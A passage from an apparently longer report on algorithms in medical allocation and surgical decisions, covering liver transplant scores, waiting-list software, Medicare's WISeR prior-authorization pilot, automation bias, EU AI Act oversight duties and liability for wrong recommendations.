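MELD 3.0 added points for women. Women usually have less muscle than men and produce less creatinine, so the older formula made their kidneys look healthier than they were. In a comparison reported by Hep, a magazine about liver disease, women's share of transplants rose from 37.0% in the 12 months before the change to 41.7% in the 12 months after. Their share of new registrations also rose, from 40.1% to 43.4%, so the formula may not account for the whole increase. But the gap between the two shares narrowed from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7. The comparison's lead researcher had helped to develop MELD 3.0.

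People still make several decisions that the formula doesn't. A transplant team must decide that the woman should have a new liver before she can join the list, and her surgeon can turn down a liver when one becomes available. Her doctors can also ask for an exception score if her blood tests understate the danger, as they often do in liver cancer, and a review board decides whether to grant it. A few patients with rare, immediately life-threatening conditions go ahead of everyone with a MELD score.

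### Ranking by benefit in the United Kingdom

MELD measures urgency but not how long a patient would live with the new liver. The UK's health service wanted its formula to include both. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the existing system, in which each transplant unit chose among its own patients, with ranking by need, by results after transplant and by benefit. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life across the whole population. Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers from donors who died of brain injury to a national list ranked by benefit.

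The Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* One part of the model estimates how long the patient would survive over the next five years with the donor's liver, and another estimates how long they would survive without it. The score is the difference in days, so it estimates the treatment effect. Because it depends partly on the donor, the order of the list can change from one donor to the next.

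In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia and colleagues tested how the score treats age by applying it to data based on 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit. Older and younger patients had equally severe disease on MELD and on the UK's severity scale, but their benefit scores were very different. The figures below are medians, so the last row is not exactly the difference between the other two.

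| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The five-year limit explains much of this. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without a transplant and 12 with one. The younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. But if the score counts only the first five years, the younger patient's benefit is 2 years and the older patient's is 4.

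One can reasonably argue for putting the 65-year-old first anyway, because the younger patient can wait longer and her score will rise if her blood tests get worse. This is fair if a suitable liver arrives later, but she may spend those years too ill to work or look after her children, and the score does not account for that. Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could reach a score high enough to make a liver offer likely while their disease was still below the usual minimum severity for a transplant. Many younger patients had to be severely ill to reach that score.

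Extending the limit to 20 years would help younger patients, but it would require predictions far beyond the follow-up in most records. It would also move older people down the list because they have fewer years to gain. Statisticians can show how each limit would change the ranking, but choosing one means deciding how much a year of life at 32 should count compared with a year at 67.

The score also gave implausible results for some patients who had a liver tumour as well as chronic liver disease. Attia and colleagues objected to these results in a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. *From prediction to practice* (2026) explains that having a tumour lowered a patient's chance of being offered a liver, because the model predicted that the patient would survive longer without a transplant.

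A likely reason that patients with cancer appeared to live longer is that doctors put them on the list only when their tumours were small, often while their livers still worked fairly well, and many then had transplants before the cancer could kill them. The records would contain few deaths among these patients, so a model fitted to those records would underestimate the danger of waiting, like the program trained on the bowel records described earlier.

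NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has defended it with results for the waiting list as a whole. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. This result is important, although it only compares the periods before and after the change. It also doesn't answer the critics, since a scheme can save lives overall and still treat particular groups badly.

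In the United States, patients with liver tumours are usually ranked for livers by exception scores, because MELD reflects their condition poorly. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that, even after several reforms to reduce their advantage, these patients wait for less time than others, are more likely to have a transplant and are less likely to die. It argues for ranking everybody by a single benefit score. The UK's experience suggests that anyone who tries this should first check how adding a tumour affects the score when nothing else changes.

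### What publishing a formula makes possible

Attia and colleagues were able to make these criticisms because they could calculate and compare scores for patients of different ages. The same openness lets a patient's doctor check a MELD score with a calculator and ask for a correction if somebody typed in the wrong sodium value. Two patients with the same results also get the same score, whichever surgeon is on call.

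People can object to a public formula before it takes effect. OPTN (2021) describes a proposal to rank patients with a calculated score ahead of patients with an exception score when their scores and blood type compatibility were the same. Some transplant professionals and patients opposed the proposal, and the committee changed it.

Machine learning might predict deaths on the waiting list better than MELD, whose accuracy has declined since its introduction. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, a 2026 review, found 17 articles on ranking liver patients with machine learning. In three of the studies, neural networks raised the AUC for predicting death within 90 days by 0.05 to 0.16. That improvement would be useful if it held up elsewhere, but the studies were small or had no test on outside data. Another model in the review was trained on data that included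 only nine deaths.

*"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness in allocating scarce treatment requires an explainable method, even where that makes it less accurate. A patient who loses a place to someone else is owed a reason they can examine and dispute. But publishing a formula doesn't make it easy to understand. The UK score has 28 inputs, and few people could see from its coefficients that a tumour would count against a patient. To find such effects, someone has to run made-up patients through the score, changing one fact at a time, and doctors who treat similar patients have to look at the results.

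Even a well-understood formula can only rank patients by the facts it includes. A patient with a diseased bile duct may have repeated infections and unbearable itching while her blood tests change little. In the United States, her doctors can take her case to the review board, a sensible way to handle patients the formula describes badly. But this depends on having a doctor who knows how to make the case, and it brings back the differences in judgement that the formula was meant to remove.

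### Waiting lists for planned surgery

Most people on surgical waiting lists need an operation such as a hip replacement, a hernia repair or cataract surgery. Hospitals often sort them into broad categories and treat them roughly in the order they joined. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British surgical organisations put patients into four main priority groups, and those in the lowest group could wait more than three months. If that group contains thousands of people, staff need some other way to choose between them.

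In the 1990s, New Zealand began using points to rank patients for some operations. *The New Zealand priority criteria project* (Hadorn and Holmes, 1997) describes the system for heart bypass surgery. Patients received up to 100 points, based on factors such as how narrow their arteries were, how bad their chest pain was and whether the illness threatened their ability to work, care for dependants or live independently. Doctors wanted to operate on everyone with at least 25 points, but government funding covered only patients with at least 35.

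Newer software estimates each patient's medical risk from hospital records. Hospitals in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, have used a program from C2-Ai to help prioritise people waiting for planned operations. Such programs can identify low-priority patients who are more likely than others in their category to have complications, so staff can call them in for a review.

The ranking depends on which risk the software uses. The table shows two hypothetical patients and their illustrative chances of a serious complication.

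| | Surgery now | Surgery in six months | Added risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 8% | 9% | 1 percentage point |
| Patient B | 2% | 10% | 8 percentage points |

As with the medic's two casualties, ranking by current risk would put patient A first, although patient B has much more to lose by waiting. Surgical risk calculators such as POTTER estimate something close to the first column. To fill in the other columns, developers need to know what happened to similar patients who waited on the list, including those who became too ill for surgery and were removed from it.

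It is also hard to tell whether reordering a waiting list has helped. After a hospital adopts the software, fewer waiting patients may need emergency care simply because the list has become shorter. A convincing evaluation would compare patients on reordered lists with similar patients on lists that staff managed as usual. It would count harm to patients the software moved down as well as benefit to those it moved up.

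### Ranking by cost when the aim is need

Developers often train a program to predict something already in the records because what they care about is harder to measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that this can cause serious problems. They studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing help and more appointments. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it ranked patients by the expected cost of their care.

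Because the software used cost as a substitute for illness, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Sick people usually cost more, but less money was spent on Black patients, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

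The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

A surgical waiting list could go wrong in the same way. If software ranked patients by how often they contacted the hospital about their pain, people who couldn't take time off work to call, or who had given up on getting an answer, would move down the list.

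### Medicare's experiment with automated approval

Insurers do not rank patients against each other, but few people can afford an operation that their insurer refuses to cover. Many American insurers require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorization. Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has rarely required it. In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot of prior authorization, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

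The pilot covers treatments that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse. According to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, these include fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024. The pilot excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

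GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the agency that audits the government for Congress, explains that a doctor doesn't strictly have to get approval before operating. The doctor can request approval from the company, either directly or through Medicare's regional contractor, or treat the patient without asking. A doctor who doesn't ask risks not getting paid, because the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

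The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the WISeR programme, explain who may refuse a request in their *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency wants automatic approval wherever possible, but software can only recommend a refusal, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review every one. This division is sensible if the main danger is refusing necessary care, although automatically approving an unnecessary neck operation could also harm a patient.

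The companies should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor treats the patient anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, either the doctor or the patient can appeal.

The payment scheme works against these safeguards. Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves. Late or inaccurate decisions reduce the companies' pay. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, reported in September 2026 that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%.

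Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. With 1,000 refusals and a good quality score, it earns $100,000. If it refuses 1,150 requests and loses 10% of its pay for poor quality, it earns $103,500. This example leaves out some of the risk, because the government takes back payment when an appeal succeeds and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes. But an appeal can correct a refusal only if somebody files one. The scheme has the same weakness as the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The scheme is meant to prevent unnecessary treatment, but it pays companies based on treatment that Medicare didn't cover, which is easier to count.

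### What has happened under WISeR

Early figures from Texas suggest that many initial decisions were wrong or premature. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report that the company there approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after further review by a physician. On those figures, more than half of the requests not approved at first were approved later. Some may have failed at first only because a document was missing, but the patients still had to wait.

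EFF reports that two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. EFF is in a legal dispute with the government and opposes the programme's secrecy, so it has an interest in highlighting the worst examples. A high refusal rate could also mean that doctors were requesting a lot of treatment that didn't meet Medicare's rules. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software was ready.

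The government's own letters confirm serious delays. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's November 2026 article in *Newsweek*, describes a warning to the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and the letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. Hanson also cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

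The best evidence on how much treatment changed comes from an October study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. According to University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% more than the trend elsewhere would predict, and the other treatments by about 20%. Treatments that the government had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the fall.

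The effect on injections weakened from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three. Doctors may have learned how to write successful requests, or the companies may have cleared some of the early backlog. Barnett, quoted by Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), questions whether the extra work is justified if it leads to "relatively little change in who gets care". A 15% fall could be a success or a failure, since Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

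Unlike MELD, WISeR had no long public debate over its formula. Medicare's rules on which patients qualify are public, but EFF says little is known about the software the companies use to apply them. A doctor can dispute the stated reason for a refusal but can't rerun the calculation. GAO concluded in May that the government should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it.

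### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

Several states have made similar rules for private insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review requests, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The software must also take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't base its decision solely on group data.

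Washington forbids insurers to refuse prior authorization on the basis of AI alone, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have comparable laws, according to *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post by Artificer Health. Three of those states are also in the WISeR pilot. State laws apply to the insurers each state regulates, while people in traditional Medicare depend on the federal programme's own rule. A company that reviews requests for both groups may therefore need different review procedures for two patients in the same town who want the same neck operation.

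These rules determine who may refuse a request, but they do little for a patient whose request gets no answer. EFF found one WISeR request that had been pending for 83 days. Nobody had refused it, so the rule requiring a clinician to review refusals did not apply.

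## Human oversight and legal responsibility

Some laws allow only clinicians to refuse insurance coverage, and hospitals promise that a surgeon will always have the final say. Both safeguards rely on the person who checks a machine's recommendation noticing when it is wrong. Whether a surgeon notices depends on how much time they have to check, what they know about the patient and what happens if nobody responds.

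### Approval, veto and audit

A hospital can have a surgeon approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. It can let the software act after a set time unless a surgeon vetoes the decision. Or it can let the software act alone and have staff audit the decisions afterwards. These arrangements match the second, third and fourth degrees of delegation.

| | Approval of each recommendation | Veto within a time limit | Audit afterwards |
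|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A surgeon has to be free for every case | A surgeon has to see the alert before the limit expires | None when the decision is made, but many staff hours later |
| Information | The patient's findings, including any the software lacks | The same, available at once | Outcomes for all patients, including those who had no operation |
| Skill | Making the decision unaided | Making it unaided and quickly | Clinical judgement and statistics |
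| If nobody responds | Nothing happens | The software's choice goes ahead | The software's choice has already gone ahead |

Suppose the only surgeon on call is two hours into an operation when software recommends urgent surgery for a man with a suspected perforated bowel. If the surgeon has to approve the recommendation, the man waits. If the recommendation takes effect unless the surgeon vetoes it within 15 minutes, the booking goes through without anyone having considered the man's case. That may turn out well, because staff can still cancel a booking. But if the software had recommended against surgery, the lack of a veto would have left him untreated.

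In an emergency, waiting for a surgeon's approval takes too long, and the time allowed for a veto runs out before the surgeon can respond. An audit causes no delay, but it comes too late to help a patient whose case went wrong. A hospital could name a second surgeon to respond when the first is operating. It could also limit the software to steps that are easy to undo, such as alerting the theatre team, until a surgeon has looked at the case.

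Audits can find problems that nobody would notice at the bedside. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to judge the program's overall accuracy.

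An audit has to be fairly large to be useful. If a program's error rate rose from 5% to 8%, staff would need to examine nearly 500 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would also need to tell which decisions were wrong, which is difficult when nobody knows how a patient would have done with the other treatment.

### When checking adds errors

A reviewer can correct the software's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. A surgeon reviews them all, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrules 5% of the correct recommendations.

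The surgeon corrects 20 of the 50 errors, so 30 remain. But 5% of the 950 correct recommendations is 47.5, so the total is about 78 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed anything. Review reduces the number of errors only if

software's error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − software's error rate) × share of correct recommendations overruled

Here the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Correct recommendations outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so overruling even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors.

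Review would become worthwhile if the surgeon overruled fewer than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations. With the same surgeon, it would also become worthwhile if the software's error rate were above about 11%. If a hospital buys more accurate software, a review that used to help may therefore start to do harm.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but often they aren't. A missed perforation, for example, is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. If the errors the surgeon catches are on average at least 2.4 times as harmful as those the surgeon introduces, the review is worthwhile even though it increases the total number of errors.

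The hospital could also review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software marks 200 of its recommendations as uncertain, and these include 35 of the 50 errors. The table shows the result if the surgeon is as accurate as before.

| | Software errors left | Correct recommendations overruled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Review of all 1,000 cases | 30 | 47.5 | About 78 |
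| Review of 200 doubtful cases | 36 | 8 | About 44 |

At five minutes a case, this would take about 17 hours of the surgeon's time instead of 83. It works only if the software's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors and the surgeon does not review the other cases. Sending a surgeon only the uncertain cases would probably work better than displaying a confidence rating next to every case, since dispatchers in the Swedish ambulance trial took little notice of such a rating.

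### Automation bias

The 40% in this example is invented, but experiments suggest that it isn't too pessimistic. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested rating for each that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

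The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a hospital, because real software usually makes fewer errors and no patient's care depended on the answers.

People can also miss a problem because software fails to flag it. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' typical sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But surgeons could similarly overlook a patient whom triage software doesn't flag.

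Training did not prevent automation bias in the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors, chosen at random.

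Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those three fell by about 28 points. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless. Untrained doctors might have done worse.

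Better explanations may not solve the problem either. Sánchez points out that an explanation produced after the fact can increase a doctor's trust in a program without helping the doctor tell good advice from bad. Doctors also follow bad advice from other people. In a 2021 experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

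Human oversight seems to depend on how easily the doctor can check the machine's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software has marked. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests the readers were not missing more. A surgeon, by contrast, has to go through most of the decision again to check a recommendation to operate.

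Doctors may also be less easily influenced at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which some doctors could read a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers checked whether these doctors had copied the assessments, but their notes on diagnosis, tests and treatment were indistinguishable from those of other doctors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers did not plant any errors in the assessments, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

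### Loss of skill

All three forms of oversight need people who can make the decision without the machine, and those people may get less practice once the machine is in use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths, and compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

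The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The fall of six percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. But they did not assign examinations to the software at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. Nobody knows whether the doctors would have recovered their earlier detection rate after a few weeks without the software.

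Sánchez found no other direct evidence of this kind, and spotting growths on a screen is a different skill from deciding whether to operate. A study of an older technology, the CT scan, is closer to surgical judgement. *German surgeons' perspective on the application of artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Henn, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2025) cites this research on doctors who ordered abdominal scans between 2005 and 2019. As scans became more common, the doctors' suspected diagnoses matched the final ones less often. Relying on scans may have made the doctors' reasoning worse, or they may have ordered scans earlier, before they had a firm suspicion.

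A hospital could protect surgeons' skills by asking them to record their own decision before they see the software's. This would also show how often the two differ. But it takes time, and in an emergency a busy surgeon might enter whatever is quickest.

### How surgeons use risk scores

Experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors follow machines too readily, but research on surgical risk calculators suggests that surgeons take in the calculated risk and then do what they would have done anyway.

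In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (2016), Sacks and colleagues gave a national sample of American surgeons written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. A randomly chosen group also received figures from a risk calculator. These surgeons estimated the risk of surgery more accurately than the others, and their estimates varied less, but they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation.

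A later experiment had a similar result. *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior* describes a visual display of risk, designed with urologists and tested on written cases such as prostate cancer. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making* reports that the display made surgeons' risk estimates more alike, but not their recommendations.

One likely reason is that calculators usually estimate the risk of operating, while surgeons disagree more about the rest of the decision. In a companion study by Sacks's team, more than 750 surgeons judged four cases, and in three of them they split almost evenly on whether to operate (HealthExec, *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely*). They were more likely to operate if they expected a large benefit from surgery or a high risk without it. Differences in how they judged risks and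 benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions (*Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate*, 2016).

*Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery* reports the same pattern among shoulder surgeons considering an operation that makes more room for a painful tendon. Depending on the case, between 4% and 25% of the surgeons would have operated. Those surgeons put the chance of benefit at 70% to 79%, compared with 15% to 29% among those who would not have operated. The two groups differed much less about the chance of harm. A calculator that predicted only complications would not have reduced their disagreement about benefit.

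In interviews, surgeons give further reasons for ignoring risk estimates. Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, interviewed 20 surgeons who treat emergencies in one American health system. Many said they already knew what to do, the calculators left out important facts, or they had no time. Some avoided looking because a high estimate would only make them feel worse about an operation they considered unavoidable. Hewitt, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Laparotomy Risk Assessment*, heard similar complaints from 15 surgeons and trainees in Australia. One remedy suggested in that study was a prompt when staff book the operating theatre.

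The American surgeons also described showing patients a calculator's score to support advice they had already decided to give. One said that he used calculators to "talk a lot of people out of surgery". Another admitted to using them as he pleased. In the survey *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, surgeons also reported using calculators more when they wanted to dissuade patients or families. Others put the score in the medical record to show later that they had discussed the risk. None of this is necessarily dishonest, but a calculator used this way doesn't check the surgeon's judgement.

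The German survey by Henn and colleagues asked about AI more generally. Of the 263 surgeons who responded in late 2023, 60% thought that AI could help sort patients with acute abdominal pain by urgency, but only 25% thought that it could prevent unnecessary treatment. The most common worry, shared by 81%, was loss of decision-making skill. Some 19% wanted no AI in clinical decisions. Fewer than a third considered current decisions about abdominal pain to be standardised. The surgeons had chosen to answer an email invitation, so they may not be typical.

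### What the EU AI Act requires

The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems classed as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including emergency healthcare patient triage and setting priorities for sending ambulances. Software that recommends an operation is not on that list, but it will usually be high-risk because it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess before sale.

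Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

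The Act doesn't require a surgeon to approve every recommendation. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so a hospital could make a case for having a surgeon approve each recommendation or for giving the surgeon a veto. Relying on audits alone would be harder to justify, because Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use.

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard if doctors with 20 hours of education about AI still follow its errors. Sánchez warns that a hospital can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" with a signature from someone who has not examined the recommendation. He suggests measuring how often clinicians overrule the software, but notes that a rate near zero could mean either that they accept everything or that the software is very good.

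These duties will apply later than planned. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including most medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The medical device rules apply in the meantime. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are made solely by automated means.

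### Who answers for a wrong indication

Suppose software recommends immediate surgery for the woman with the inflamed gallbladder because it has no access to her heart records. The surgeon agrees, and the woman has a heart attack during the operation. She could have a claim against the surgeon, the hospital or the company that made the software, depending on what each did wrong.

The surgeon is liable for negligence if a competent surgeon would have asked about her heart. The software's recommendation is a weak defence, because the surgeon still made the decision. The hospital may be liable as the surgeon's employer, or for its own failures, such as not connecting the software to the heart records or not training staff to use it. The maker may be liable if the software was defective, for example if it gave a firm recommendation without warning that essential information was missing.

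In *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026) examine these questions for orthopaedic surgery in Europe, particularly Italy. They conclude that the surgeon currently remains responsible for the decision to operate. An Italian law of September 2025 supports this by treating AI as a tool that assists professionals. But the researchers found no relevant court decisions, so their conclusion is an argument about how the law should work.

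They also expect that as software becomes better validated, surgeons will need stronger reasons to depart from it. This could make automation bias worse. If a surgeon has to write a justification for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, accepting it is quicker and legally safer. Yet a surgeon who follows bad advice can also be sued. Sánchez cites a sensible suggestion by Daniel Sokol, who writes on medical ethics, that doctors should record their reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation. According to Sokol, the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

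The new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the maker. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

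The company can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the surgeon should have caught the mistake. It can also be liable for faults introduced by a later update. But a wrong recommendation doesn't by itself prove that the software was defective. If the company has disclosed that its program is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, a patient who is one of the 50 may have no claim. She would have a better case if the program was much less accurate for people with heart disease and the company had not warned anyone.

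The directive does not cover a surgeon's advice, so claims against surgeons and hospitals still depend on each country's own law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but abandoned them in 2025. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, asks whether the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer or programmer should be responsible for harm, and argues that the profession should decide this before an accident happens. A hospital can settle part of the question in its contract with the manufacturer by stating who checks the data, who installs updates and who pays if either fails.

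### What the patient must be told

Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain what it involves, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Basile and colleagues argue that a surgeon who used AI to decide that surgery was needed must explain that too, including the possibility that the software is wrong. A patient who doesn't know that software influenced the advice has less reason to ask for a second opinion. The Italian law requires professionals to tell people when they use AI. Jacobs adds that patients should know who or what will perform the operation and who is accountable if it goes wrong.

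The AI Act will add a duty to inform people when a system listed in Annex III helps to make a decision about them. If the decision seriously affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights, they can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. These rights will cover emergency triage software, but not a program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient could therefore have a clearer right to be told about the software that triaged her than about the software that recommended her operation. National rules on consent may provide the missing rights.

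The surgeon could tell the woman with the inflamed gallbladder that a program recommended surgery within two days, that it did not take her heart into account, and why the surgeon agrees or disagrees. She doesn't need a technical explanation of machine learning. The surgeon should tell her about the recommendation even when it conflicts with the surgeon's plan, because mentioning it only when it supports the plan uses it to pressure her. There is no time for this conversation at the triage desk, where a short notice may be all that is practical.

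### Whether surgeons should remain in charge

Prokar Dasgupta, a surgeon who specialises in robotic operations, and his colleagues published an analysis of AI in surgical robots in 2026. In the publisher's announcement, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, he says that "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers" because safe surgery needs a clear chain of authority. This argument is persuasive during an operation, when a team has to act quickly and know whose instructions to follow.

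The argument for human control is less persuasive for decisions made before the operation. The strongest objection is that putting a person in charge of a better decision-maker can make the results worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The Swedish dispatchers would also have chosen slightly better if they had never overruled their software. Surgeons disagree so much about identical patients that many of their decisions must be wrong, and keeping them in charge preserves those errors along with their good judgement.

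This argument is strong where researchers can measure the right answer, but they seldom can when the question is whether to operate. Goh and colleagues tested diagnosis, using cases that somebody had already written up. In the Australian aneurysm study, the hospital's team knew important facts that the models' summaries left out. A surgeon can also ask the patient what she wants and adjust the advice to her answer.

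These are reasons to let surgeons make most decisions about whether to operate for now, but they depend on what the software can do and what information it has. If a trial showed that patients with a particular condition did better when surgeons could not overrule a program, preserving surgeons' authority would be a poor reason to give those patients worse care. The patients could still refuse an operation that the program recommended.

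## The evidence needed before a decision is delegated

A trial in which surgeons could not overrule a program would be unethical unless safer tests had already gone well. Suppose a program decides whether a patient with an inflamed gallbladder should have it removed within two days, or take antibiotics and have the operation some weeks later. Its developers would need to test it in several stages, and at each stage they could answer only some of the questions about it.

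### Defining the decision

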